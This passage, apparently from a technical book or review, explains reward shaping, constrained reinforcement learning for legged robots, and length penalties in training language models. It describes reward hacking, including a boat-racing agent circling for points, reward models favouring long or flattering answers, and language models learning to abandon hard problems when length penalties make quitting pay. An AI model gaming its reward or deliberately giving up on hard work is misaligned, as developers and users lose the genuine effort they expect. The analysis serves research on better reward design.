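The bracket is the safe shaping term, and the remainder is an extra reward for states with high potential. If the potential is minus the distance to the flag in metres and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a robot 10 metres away receives an extra penalty of 0.1 per step. This gives the robot a reason to hurry that the designer may not have intended, and it will accept a higher action cost to arrive sooner.

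An action cost can't be a difference in potential. The formula $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ does not contain the action, so two actions that lead from the same state to the same next state must get the same shaping reward. Suppose a joint is resting against its end stop, and the policy pushes it into the stop with a torque of 0.2 or 1. The joint stays where it is either way, but with HalfCheetah's action-cost weight, the penalty is 0.004 for the first torque and 0.1 for the second.

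In some simulators, each action leads to a different next state, so no such pair exists, but a loop still shows that the action cost is not potential-based. When a robot leaves a position and later returns to exactly the same state, the undiscounted potential differences cancel, while the squared torques can only add up. The action cost therefore penalises moving around a loop more than staying put. The designer wants this effect, so making the cost potential-based would defeat its purpose.

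A penalty on signed mechanical work, which counts braking as negative, is only partly potential-based. The part of the work that changes the body's mechanical energy is a difference in potential, so it almost cancels over a long walk. With accurate physics, the penalty therefore acts mainly on the energy lost to friction and impacts.

| Reward term | Difference in potential? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
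| Closeness to a destination, as $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ | Yes | Guides learning only |
| Metres gained towards a destination, no discounting | Yes | Guides learning only |
| Metres gained towards a destination, with discounting | Not quite | Guides learning and adds a reason to hurry |
| Reward for approaching, no penalty for retreating | No | Can make circling profitable |
| Forward speed with no destination | Yes, but the final potential varies | Defines the objective |
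| Action cost | No | Changes the best policy on purpose |
| Survival bonus | Only if a robot that fell received the rest of its bonus at once | Makes longer episodes worth more |

### Writing a useful potential

The theorem allows any potential, including a useless one. The ideal potential for each state is the best return obtainable from it, as Klassen notes. The best action in every state then has an expected shaped reward of zero and any worse action has a negative one, so the learner only has to look one step ahead. A designer who knew those returns would already have solved the task, so in practice the designer has to estimate them.

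Ng and colleagues tried this on a grid where the agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. Each step gives a reward of −1. An attempted move succeeds with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Away from the edges, the random moves cancel on average, so an agent heading for the goal advances about 0.8 squares per step. The researchers therefore estimated the return as minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. With this estimate as the potential, trying to move towards the goal has an expected reward of −1 + 1 = 0, and trying to move away has an expected reward of −1 − 1 = −2. Without it, both have a reward of −1, and the agent can't tell them apart until it has reached the goal at least once.

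They also tested a version with four numbered flags, which the agent had to collect in order before going to the goal. Here the potential was

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

where $n$ is the number of subgoals completed and $t$ is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly from the start. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of $t$. The agent can collect that reward only once, because the state includes the flags it already has.

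Without such a record, the agent may be able to earn the same reward for intermediate progress repeatedly. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners that received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The intended goal was to finish the race quickly, but the best policy became going in circles and hitting the same blocks.

Many algorithms keep Q-values, which are estimates of the return that will follow each action in each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner whose initial Q-values include the potential makes the same updates throughout training as one that starts without it and receives the shaping reward. For a broad class of policies, the two learners also behave identically. A potential therefore works like a first guess about how good each state is. A good guess leaves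 the learner less to discover, but it has to correct a bad one from experience. Designers of robot policies still add the shaping reward, because setting a neural network's initial estimates to a chosen function is harder than filling in a table.

Sometimes the designer knows something about actions, such as "brake before the corner", that a potential over states can't express directly. In 2003, Wiewiora and colleagues extended the method to potentials that depend on both state and action. In one version, the shaping term is

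$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', a') - \Phi(s, a)$$

where $a'$ is the next action. The sum still telescopes, but it leaves $-\Phi(s, a)$, which depends on the action the agent is choosing now. The learner has to add the potential back before it compares actions. Suppose braking is worth 10 and coasting 9, and the designer recommends braking with a potential of 5. The learned values will be 5 for braking and 9 for coasting. An agent that compares these numbers directly will coast, against both the advice and the true values, while one that adds the 5 back will brake. A designer therefore can't simply insert an action-dependent potential into the reward and leave the learning algorithm as it was.

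### Where the guarantee fails

The theorem can fail in implementation, most often because a terminal state's potential isn't zero. Suppose the potential is the number of metres a robot has advanced, and the episode ends if it falls. A robot that lunges 8 metres and falls should lose 8 on the last step, when the potential drops to zero. If the code omits this, the robot keeps the 8, and lunging scores better than falling at the start, even if the designer considers both equally useless. A robot that successfully walks 10 metres to the goal should likewise lose 10 on its last step. These deductions keep the shaping term from favouring one ending over another, though they can look like a bug in the logs.

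An episode cut off by a time limit needs different treatment, because the task would have continued. The learning algorithm should estimate the return still to come from the last state, and that estimate already accounts for the state's potential. If the software treats the cut-off as a real ending and doesn't set the potential to zero, the shaping term favours policies that are in a high-potential state when time runs out.

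Clipping, one of the remedies for robots that fall on purpose, can also break the guarantee, which depends on the negative shaping terms. In the four-state example with potential-based shaping, a step right earns 2 and a step left loses 4. If the software raises every negative reward to zero, a round trip earns 2, and the agent again has a reason to shuttle back and forth.

Even a correct implementation guarantees only that the best policy stays the same, not that training will find it. Suppose a robot is standing at a wall, with its destination 1 metre away on the other side and the only door 5 metres along the wall. If the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the destination, the robot loses about 4.1 in shaping reward by walking to the door before it can regain any of it. A learner that explores only a little will stay at the wall. Measuring distance along the shortest walkable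 route would fix this, but the designer then needs a map. Balancing and running have no obvious equivalent of a map, so a good potential for them is much harder to write.

### Tests on humanoid robots

Most studies of potential-based shaping have used grids and other small problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim et al., 2023) compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot, a much more complex system. Potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally, but its terms were significantly more robust to changes in their scale and therefore easier to tune.

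The theorem helps to explain this result. Multiplying an ordinary shaping term by ten may change the best policy, but multiplying a potential-based term by ten can change only how the agent learns. The drawback is that a designer who wants a level body for its own sake, perhaps because the robot carries a camera, can't get it from a potential-based posture term, since the best policy is the same with or without that term.

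Designers can also withdraw guidance before training ends, as Choi and colleagues did with their tilted gravity and temporary reward terms. For forward commands, the tilt started at 5 degrees, stayed there for a time, and then fell linearly to zero. On a 33-kilogram robot, a 5-degree tilt supplies about 28 joules per metre, roughly a quarter of the positive work that the baseline robot did at 1 metre per second. In simulation, the full method lowered the final cost of transport by 6.8 to 15.2 per cent at commanded speeds from 0.5 to 2.0 metres per second.

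Temporary guidance of this kind gives the designer more freedom than potential-based shaping, which this 2026 study did not test. The temporary terms can favour any behaviour, and the designer can change the physics as well as the reward. But the designer has to choose when to withdraw the guidance, and until then the learner is training for a different task. A potential-based term can stay in place throughout training.

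## Replacing a penalty with a limit

A designer often knows how much torque or energy a robot may use, but not which penalty weight will keep it within that limit. For example, a motor may be rated for 3 newton metres, or a battery may have to last an hour. A penalty weight can't express such a requirement directly, because the torque or energy the robot uses also depends on every other reward term. The designer can instead write the requirement as a constraint and let the algorithm set the weight.

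### A price that adjusts itself

A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a second running total. Each step produces a cost as well as a reward, for example the squared torque or the power in watts. The designer sets a budget $d$ for the total cost, and the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R(\pi)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ is its average total cost. Algorithms usually discount the cost too, so a limit of $D$ per step becomes a budget of $D/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, an average of 2.5 watts corresponds to a budget of 250.

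Standard learning algorithms maximise a single number, so many methods convert the constraint into a price by using the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, the best policy is the same as under an ordinary penalty with weight $\lambda$, because $\lambda d$ is a constant. But $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, changes during training. The algorithm improves the policy for a while at the current price, measures the cost over recent episodes, and then updates the price:

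$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \beta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big).$$

The penalty weight rises while the robot is over its limit and falls while it is under. The step size $\beta$ sets how fast the weight changes. The weight never drops below zero, since a negative weight would reward wasted effort.

The one-torque robot illustrates the update. Its speed is $2\max(0, a - 0.25)$ and its effort is $a^2$. Suppose the designer allows an average effort of 0.36 per step, $\beta$ is 0.5, and the learner finds the best torque after every update.

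| Updates so far | Price $\lambda$ | Best torque | Effort | Excess over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Many | 1.67 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 |

The designer chose the limit of 0.36, and the algorithm found the penalty weight that meets it, 1.67. If the designer later doubles the reward for speed, the algorithm raises the weight to 3.33 and the torque stays at 0.6. If the weight were fixed at 1.67, the same change would make full torque the best action.

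### Average limits and per-step limits

If the designer reduces the limit to 0.16 and applies it to every step, the robot can use a torque of at most 0.4. It then walks steadily at 0.3 metres per second, the slow walk that no fixed weight on squared effort can produce.

If the limit applies to the average, the robot can again do slightly better by alternating between half torque and standing still. Moving for 64 per cent of the time uses up the limit exactly (0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16) and gives an average speed of 0.32 metres per second. An average limit produces this stop-and-go motion, while a per-step limit produces a steady walk that is 0.02 metres per second slower. An average limit suits quantities that matter in total, such as the energy drawn from a battery, but a per-step limit is better for those that can do damage in an instant, such as the torque on a gear.

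The usual constraint applies to the average over episodes, so a robot that uses 120 joules in half its episodes and none in the others meets a budget of 60 joules per episode.

The example with an average limit of 0.16 also shows why multipliers can oscillate. When the multiplier is just below 2, the best torque is about 0.5, whose square exceeds the limit by 0.09, so the multiplier rises. Above 2, the robot stands still and is 0.16 under the limit, so the multiplier falls. In the long run, the robot moves during 64 per cent of the updates. Averaged over training, it meets the limit, but the policy that the designer saves at the end either exceeds the limit or doesn't move.

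A designer can limit torque at each step by restricting the range of actions. Contact forces and joint speeds are harder to limit because they depend on how the robot responds. One option is to penalise only the excess over the limit. In the model, a fixed penalty of this kind can enforce a limit on torque. A penalty of $\alpha\max(0, a^2 - 0.16)$ makes 0.4 the best torque for any $\alpha$ of at least 2.5, because walking at the limit then earns 0.3 with no penalty.

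### Minimising power at a required speed

A designer can also reverse the problem by setting a minimum level of task performance and minimising effort. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) did this in *Value constrained model-free continuous control* to discourage bang-bang control. Their multiplier applies to the task reward, and it rises while the robot performs below the required level and falls once the robot exceeds it.

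The first tests used three benchmark tasks with a required reward of 0.9 out of 1 per step. On the cart-and-pole task, all the policies earned nearly the same reward in the second half of the episode. The average control penalty was 1.459 with no control term in the reward, 0.074 with the benchmark's own fixed control term, and 0.013 with the constraint. For a standing humanoid, the penalties were 37.3, 27.0 and 4.5, in the same order. For a walking humanoid, the constrained policy reduced the penalty by slowing down, and its reward fell from 0.99 to 0.90, the required minimum. These comparisons used only the benchmark's default control term, so a better-tuned fixed penalty might have done as well.

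In a more thorough test, Bohez and colleagues simulated Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, on rough ground, with forward speed as the reward and motor power as the main penalty. With a fixed penalty weight and no cap on the speed reward, they couldn't get it to walk at a moderate speed. At a weight of 0.003, the robot stood still. At 0.001 and below, it moved at about 1.25 metres per second and reached the end of the course before time ran out. The one-torque model predicts this kind of jump between standing and moving.

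They then capped the speed reward at the target to make the comparison fairer to the fixed penalty. The table compares the constraint with a fixed penalty weight of 0.001, which tracked the target speeds at least as well as any other fixed weight they tried. Each figure is an average over four training runs, and the power figures include a penalty for collisions between the legs and the body.

| Required speed | Fixed weight: speed | Fixed weight: power | Constraint: speed | Constraint: power |
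|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0.09 m/s | 104 W | 0.11 m/s | 127 W |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.36 m/s | 155 W | 0.34 m/s | 90 W |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 251 W | 0.55 m/s | 143 W |

The constrained robot used about 42 per cent less power and stayed closer to the target at 0.3 and 0.5 metres per second, but it had no advantage at 0.1.

Using one multiplier for the whole task made the robot swing between walking too slowly and too fast during training. The researchers therefore trained the network that estimates returns to output a separate multiplier for each state. The speed requirement then applied to the expected return from every state, and the robot tracked 0.5 metres per second much more closely. However, a single policy trained for targets from 0 to 0.5 metres per second fell short when given a target of 0.6, and its penalty more than doubled, because its longer strides made the legs collide.

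The method also worked on a physical Sawyer robot arm, which had to reach a target while keeping a cube visible to a camera 95 per cent of the time. For about the first 200 training steps, the algorithm put all the weight on visibility. After that, the weight shifted to about 80 per cent on reaching and 20 per cent on visibility.

### Eleven limits and three rewards

Reward functions for legged robots often have ten or more terms, many of which stand in for hardware limits. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) kept three terms, which reward following commands, low torque and smooth actions, and turned the rest into 11 constraints. Six of these limit how often something happens. For example, joints may be outside their permitted speed range at most 2.5 per cent of the time. The other five limit averages, such as how fast the feet slip while touching the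 ground.

They used a logarithmic barrier instead of a Lagrange multiplier. The barrier adds $\log(d - J_C)/t$ to the objective for each constraint, which is equivalent to a price of

$$\frac{1}{t\,(d - J_C)}$$

on a small increase in cost. With $t = 100$, the price is 0.02 when the policy is 0.5 under budget and 1 when it is 0.01 under. A policy well inside a limit can almost ignore it, and the price rises steeply as the policy approaches the limit.

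With this arrangement, Kim and colleagues trained seven simulated robots with masses from 11 to 135 kilograms. Of the three reward weights, they changed only the torque weight between robots, although they also had to change some limits to suit body size and shape. They also ran two of the robots outdoors. In about 25 minutes of data from one of these two, the joints exceeded their position limits 0.7 per cent of the time, their speed limits 0.1 per cent and their torque limits 0.2 per cent, against a permitted 2.5 per cent.

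They also compared penalties with constraints on a simpler task, in which a robot had to stop hitting the ground with its body, stop slipping and adopt a trot. With penalties, this took nine rounds of training. The engineer raised the body-contact weight from 1 to 100 to 10,000, searched for a slip weight, and then found that a gait weight strong enough to produce the trot made slipping slightly worse. With constraints, it took three rounds, one for each limit, and the final robot tracked speed a little better. The method's developers ran this demonstration themselves and raised the weights in large jumps, so the nine-to-three ratio is only a rough guide.

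Even with constraints, Kim and colleagues still had to design the remaining rewards. On their reference robot, a controller trained with 12 reward terms at first followed velocity commands better than the constrained controller, with an error of 0.359 compared with 0.498. The constrained controller's error fell to 0.367 after the researchers changed the shape of its tracking reward and retuned its reward weights. The barrier also needs tuning. With $t = 10$, the robot stayed far inside its limits but did worse at its task, and with $t = 1000$, it exceeded a limit on unwanted body motion. However, one setting worked for all seven robots.

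### Losing future reward for each violation

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "constraints as terminations", use a simpler method based on the incentive not to fall. Each violation reduces the reward for the current step and all later ones by a fraction

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i\,\min\!\left(\frac{\text{excess over limit } i}{\text{largest recent excess}},\; 1\right).$$

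Here $p_i$ is the largest fraction of the reward from that point on that a violation of limit $i$ can remove. The simulated episode continues after a violation, so the learner can still practise recovering. Suppose $p_i$ is 0.25 and a joint exceeds its torque limit by 1 newton metre, when the largest recent excess was 2. Then $\delta$ is 0.125, and a robot that would have earned 100 from that point on loses 12.5. If the joint exceeded the limit by the same amount on every step, with a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the robot's return would fall from 100 to about 6.5.

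The designer doesn't have to choose a budget, and dividing each excess by the largest recent one makes violations in newton metres comparable with violations in radians. Rewards must never be negative, however. Otherwise the robot could avoid future losses by violating a limit, which would give it the same incentive as a robot that falls to escape its penalties.

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the method on the four-legged robot Solo12. In simulation on flat ground, their policies earned more reward than a more complex constrained method and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the other method. When every violation removed all future reward, the robot learned nothing, because an untrained robot always breaks some limit and so could never earn enough reward to learn from. The researchers therefore removed all future reward only for body collisions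 and excessive foot forces, and raised $p_i$ for the other limits from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

Kordos and colleagues used the same technique to compare constraints with penalties. The robot had the same limits on torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, change in action and body tilt in each version. In the penalty version, exceeding a limit reduced the reward by a fixed multiple of the excess. The constrained policies broke their most-violated limit on 0.50 per cent of steps, compared with 1.9 per cent for the penalised policies and 53.4 per cent for policies with neither constraints nor penalties. The penalised policies exceeded the torque limit of 20 newton metres by as much as 37.8 newton metres.

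This supports using constraints, but the researchers tested penalties less thoroughly. They used one weight for all five limits, tried only three values of it, and trained three runs at each value, compared with 12 runs for the constrained version. Separate weights might have narrowed the gap, but they would have required the tuning that constraints are meant to avoid.

### An energy budget for a humanoid

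Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, applied the Lagrangian method to the energy use of BRUCE, a humanoid 70 centimetres tall with a mass of 4.8 kilograms. At a walking speed of 0.1 metres per second, its budget was 60 joules for a 24-second episode, or an average of 2.5 watts. A second constraint required the left and right legs to respond in mirror image. Both multipliers started at zero. (The paper prints the update with a minus sign in front of the excess, which would lower the price when the robot overspends. This is presumably a misprint.)

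Over ten training runs in simulation, the robot settled at its 60-joule budget and rarely fell. The researchers also tried nine fixed energy weights between 0.001 and 0.1, but none gave a satisfactory result, because low weights saved little energy and high weights made the robot fall often. Huang and colleagues report that, on the physical robot, their method used about 2.3 times less energy than learning with a fixed penalty and about six times less than model-predictive control.

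All nine fixed weights failed, even though a multiplier that has settled is itself a fixed weight. The right value may have lain between two of the weights tested. Or the multiplier may have worked because it began at zero and rose slowly, which let the robot learn to walk before the energy penalty became large. A designer can get the same effect by raising a penalty gradually. The comparison with constant weights can't distinguish between these explanations. A weight that rises on a preset schedule to the multiplier's final value would be a better test.

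Huang and colleagues still had to search for the budget, starting from the energy use of a robot trained with penalties and trying successive thresholds. Each search took around four hours. The budget also depends on speed. They allowed 80 joules at 0.2 metres per second, which is about 17 joules per metre, compared with 25 at the slower speed. But joules are easier to reason about than penalty weights, because a designer can compare them with the robot's battery capacity.

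### When a limit is worth the trouble

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) proposes using constraints to specify behaviour in general, with Lagrangian methods to find the weights. Researchers had previously used constraints almost entirely for safety. The paper divides applied work into four steps: describing the wanted behaviour, writing a reward function whose best policy is that behaviour, training, and checking the result. Most research concerns training, but writing the reward function is often the hard step for an engineer. According to the abstract, reprinted in the thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), hand-tuning a reward takes several rounds and is prone to reward hacking. Roy and colleagues tested their proposal on control tasks relevant to video-game characters.

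Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the argument to deep learning as a whole. They object to treating a non-negotiable requirement as a trade-off merely because a fixed penalty is convenient. They also present the arguments against their view. Fixed penalties work with ordinary training software and often give adequate results. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, because the algorithm estimates the cost from small samples and training a neural network isn't guaranteed to reach the best solution. A model that meets a limit on its training data may also break it on new data. They reply that models trained with penalties don't necessarily generalise any better.

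They also accept that some preferences, often including those about effort, have no natural threshold. If every joule saved is slightly useful, an energy budget is the wrong tool, because a robot that is under budget has no reason to save more. BRUCE, for example, settled at its 60-joule budget rather than below it. A designer who wants the lowest possible energy use can keep the energy penalty, or set a minimum speed and minimise power, as Bohez and colleagues did.

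Some limits are impossible to meet. If a designer requires 1.6 metres per second from the one-torque robot, whose top speed is 1.5, the multiplier on speed keeps rising throughout training and effort stops mattering. Bohez and colleagues cap their multiplier, which keeps training numerically stable but can't make the target reachable. They also note that a requirement may be reachable overall but not in every state. For example, a pendulum that is still swinging up can't earn the reward for being upright. A barrier has a related problem at the start of training, because the logarithm is undefined while the policy is over its limit. Kim and colleagues raise each limit to slightly above the current policy's cost, then tighten it as the policy improves.

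Huang and colleagues found that training became unstable as they added constraints, and suggested that humanoids have fewer policies that satisfy every constraint. But Kim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid, Atlas, with 11 constraints. The two groups used different algorithms and robots, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

A learner with a multiplier will also violate the constraint during training, because the multiplier rises only after the limit is broken. This is harmless in simulation but can be expensive on a physical robot. Violations also continue after training. At 50 actions per second, a violation rate of 0.5 per cent means one every four seconds on average. Kordos and colleagues say their method gives no formal safety guarantee when the robot is running. If a single overload could break a gear, the motor controller should enforce the limit itself.

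### Limiting the wrong quantity

A limit can match the true objective as poorly as a penalty can. Chane-Sane and colleagues limited body tilt, among other things, to make the robot Solo12 walk naturally, but a robot has to tilt its body to climb. When these limits applied everywhere, the physical robot crossed 34 per cent of the obstacles in a course of stairs, a slope and a platform, compared with 79 per cent when they applied only on flat ground.

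Those limits also covered how long each foot stays in the air and how many feet touch the ground. Kordos and colleagues found that limits of this kind kept their robot in a wasteful bounding gait. With the same energy penalty in both cases, cost of transport on flat ground was 0.43 with the gait limits and 0.28 without them. They tried three air-time thresholds, and none led to the efficient trot. Adjusting a multiplier could not have fixed this, because the robot was meeting its limits.

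Even a well-chosen energy budget limits only the total energy used. Choi and colleagues note that neither energy penalties nor energy constraints specify how the joints should share the work or how the robot should shift its weight from one leg to the other. Kordos and colleagues therefore use constraints only for what the hardware can't tolerate. They still penalize energy use, and they let the robot learn the gait.

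## Penalties on length and on drift when training language models

Engineers also use penalties when they train language models by reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt and writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token, and the policy is the neural network that gives every possible next token a probability. The main reward usually arrives only at the end and scores the whole response.

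That score can come from another network or an ordinary program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and engineers train a reward model to predict which response people will prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the final answer to a maths problem or runs tests on code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes both as imperfect stand-ins for what developers want. A reward model may favour long or flattering responses, and a program that checks only the final answer does not assess how the model reached it.

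Two penalties serve the same purpose in training language models as an action cost does in training a robot. A length penalty reduces the reward with each token the model generates, because every token takes computing time. A drift penalty reduces the reward as the model moves away from the model that training started with.

### When giving up earns more

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 per 1,000 tokens. The model can attempt a problem in full or give up after 200 tokens with a wrong answer.

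| Problem | Tokens for a full attempt | Chance of success | Expected reward, full attempt | Reward for giving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2,000 | 95% | 0.75 | −0.02 |
| Medium | 5,000 | 70% | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Hard | 8,000 | 20% | −0.60 | −0.02 |

The best policy solves the easy and medium problems and abandons the hard one. As with a robot that stands still, the model does better to give up once the penalty passes a threshold, which here depends on the problem. The hard problem is worth attempting only if the penalty per 1,000 tokens is below about 0.026, while the easy one is worth attempting up to about 0.53. At a penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, no solution longer than 10,000 tokens is worth writing, even if it is certain to be correct.

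A model can decide whether to continue as it reasons. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, that every 1,000 tokens carry a penalty of 0.1, and that the first 1,000 tokens reveal a promising approach 30 per cent of the time. Finishing then takes 3,000 more tokens and always succeeds. Looking for an approach and giving up if none appears earns 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.11 on average, so a short search is worthwhile. *OS-Pruner* (2026) treats reasoning as a repeated choice between stopping and generating more tokens. If two unfinished attempts are equally likely to be right so far but only one has a promising way forward, it can be worth continuing only that one.

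A model that usually abandons hard problems finds few correct solutions to learn from, so its chance of solving them may stay low.

The learning algorithm can make this worse. Many of these systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes responses with a positive result more likely. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, and four responses to a hard problem are all wrong, with lengths of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. Their rewards are −0.2, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.8, which GRPO converts to 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training favours the shortest wrong answer. Reducing the penalty to 0.01 per 1,000 tokens does not change the converted values, because the rewards and their standard deviation shrink by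 the same factor.

One remedy is to penalize length only in correct answers, a form of reward that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) analyses. Attempting the hard problem above then has an expected reward of 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.04, while giving up earns 0, so the model should keep trying. The penalty rate still has to be low, because at 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens would earn −0.2, less than a wrong one.

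### Length penalties in three systems from 2025

Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, compare each response with others to the same problem. If $\ell_i$ is the length of response $i$, and $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group, the length score is

$$s_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}.$$

A correct response receives a length score $s_i$, which falls linearly from 0.5 for the shortest response in its group to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong response receives $s_i$ or 0, whichever is lower. The engineers multiply this score by a weight and add it to the main reward. In a group that ranges from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, a wrong response scores 0 up to 3,000 tokens, after which the score falls to −0.5 at 5,000. Long wrong responses are therefore still penalized, but only up to a limit. Because the score depends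 on the range within the group, a group that ranges from 5,000 to 5,100 tokens gets the same spread of scores, although its responses hardly differ in length. The penalty slowed early training, so the engineers trained without it at first and added it later.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, penalises only very long responses. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and a response of $n$ tokens also receives

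$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & n \le 16{,}384 \\ (16{,}384 - n)/4{,}096 & 16{,}384 < n \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & n > 20{,}480. \end{cases}$$

DAPO's length penalty does not apply to the first 16,384 tokens, so it doesn't encourage the model to give up on a problem before then. DAPO also discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, so training never favors the shorter answers in a group where every answer is wrong.

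The score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 38 to 41 per cent when the researchers added this penalty. That gain is about one problem in 30, and it might have been different if they had added their techniques in another order. An earlier step, which ignored responses that reached the length limit, had raised the score from 30 to 36 per cent. Until then, the training system had punished those responses even if their reasoning was sound.

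Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the desired length in the prompt. Their first reward is

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.0003\,\lvert n_{\text{target}} - n\rvert$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each 1,000 tokens above or below the target costs 0.3. With a target of 3,600 tokens, a model that gives up after 200 loses 1.02, so quitting early doesn't pay. The drawback is that the model has to fill the space even when it could finish sooner.

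After training on that reward, they continued with one that treats the target as a maximum:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \times \mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n_{\text{target}} - n) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big).$$

Here "clip" keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, a shorter one earns more, and a wrong answer earns 0 at any length. The reward is never negative, so the model can't gain by giving up.

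The exact-length version scored about 1 per cent below the same underlying model trained without length targets, mainly on AIME problems. The maximum-length version matched the model trained without targets. Responses missed the requested length by about 3 per cent on average on maths problems, and by 20 to 40 per cent on unfamiliar kinds of task. The researchers had limited computing power and trained with at most 4,000 tokens, so these results are little evidence of how the method works for much longer reasoning. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a larger system that used both rewards with limits of up to 16,384 tokens.

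### Accuracy on hard problems

Accuracy on hard problems fell in some experiments and held steady or rose in others. The clearest fall was in *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), which trained a 1-billion-parameter model and subtracted 0.005 from the reward for each token. The table shows results on four sets of arithmetic word problems before training and after 50 steps. The average reward can be calculated from the accuracy and the length.

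| Problem set | Accuracy | Average tokens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9% → 35.6% | 78 → 29 | 0.15 → 0.21 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3% → 8.1% | 97 → 40 | −0.33 → −0.12 |
| MultiArith | 97.8% → 83.9% | 41 → 18 | 0.77 → 0.75 |
| SVAMP | 64.3% → 54.3% | 40 → 17 | 0.44 → 0.46 |

On three of the four sets, the reward rose while accuracy fell, so the algorithm was optimizing the reward as intended and the penalty was too large. GSM-Hard lost almost half its correct answers, the largest relative loss. Before training, an average attempt on that set earned −0.33, whereas an immediate wrong answer would have earned about zero. Accuracy figures alone can't show whether the model stopped attempting these problems or attempted them in too few steps.

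*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also reports a severe loss of accuracy on AIME and similar problems when every reasoning step carried the same fixed penalty. In *The Halt Vector* (2026), by contrast, a simple length penalty shortened responses by only 5.9 per cent, and accuracy on AMC, an easier contest than AIME, fell from 81.3 to 80.3 per cent.

Moderate penalties can also raise accuracy. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters and varied the strength of the penalty while keeping the rest of the training the same. One of their penalties was

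$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \beta\, n\, \max\!\left(p,\, \tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

where $n$ is the length, $p$ is the share of correct answers in the group and $G$ is the size of the group. A token therefore costs less on a problem that the model rarely solves.

With the best setting of this penalty, the largest model answered 24.7 per cent of AIME 2024 questions correctly, using about 6,600 tokens per response. Without a penalty, it answered 19.5 per cent correctly and used more than 12,000. On many of the tests, including code generation, accuracy was highest at a moderate length and lower when the penalty was very strong. However, the 1.7-billion-parameter model did as well without a penalty as with the best one, or slightly better.

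Longer reasoning still had a benefit that these scores do not show. When the researchers sampled many answers to each problem, the most common answer was right more often at greater lengths, but individual answers differed from it more often. Suppose that with moderate reasoning the most common answer is right on 60 per cent of problems, and 80 per cent of samples agree with it. A single answer is then right about 48 per cent of the time. If longer reasoning changes those figures to 70 and 65 per cent, a single answer is right about 46 per cent of the time, although the most common answer is right on 10 per cent more of the problems. A designer who plans to use the most common of many answers should therefore accept longer responses than one who will use a single answer.

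He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, separated problems by difficulty. Their reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus the response's length as a fraction of the maximum. After training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote shorter responses at every difficulty. Accuracy hardly changed on the hardest problems, where the model had little accuracy to lose because it had rarely solved them before. Accuracy often rose on problems it had solved between a quarter and half of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had often abandoned a correct answer in longer responses to these problems.

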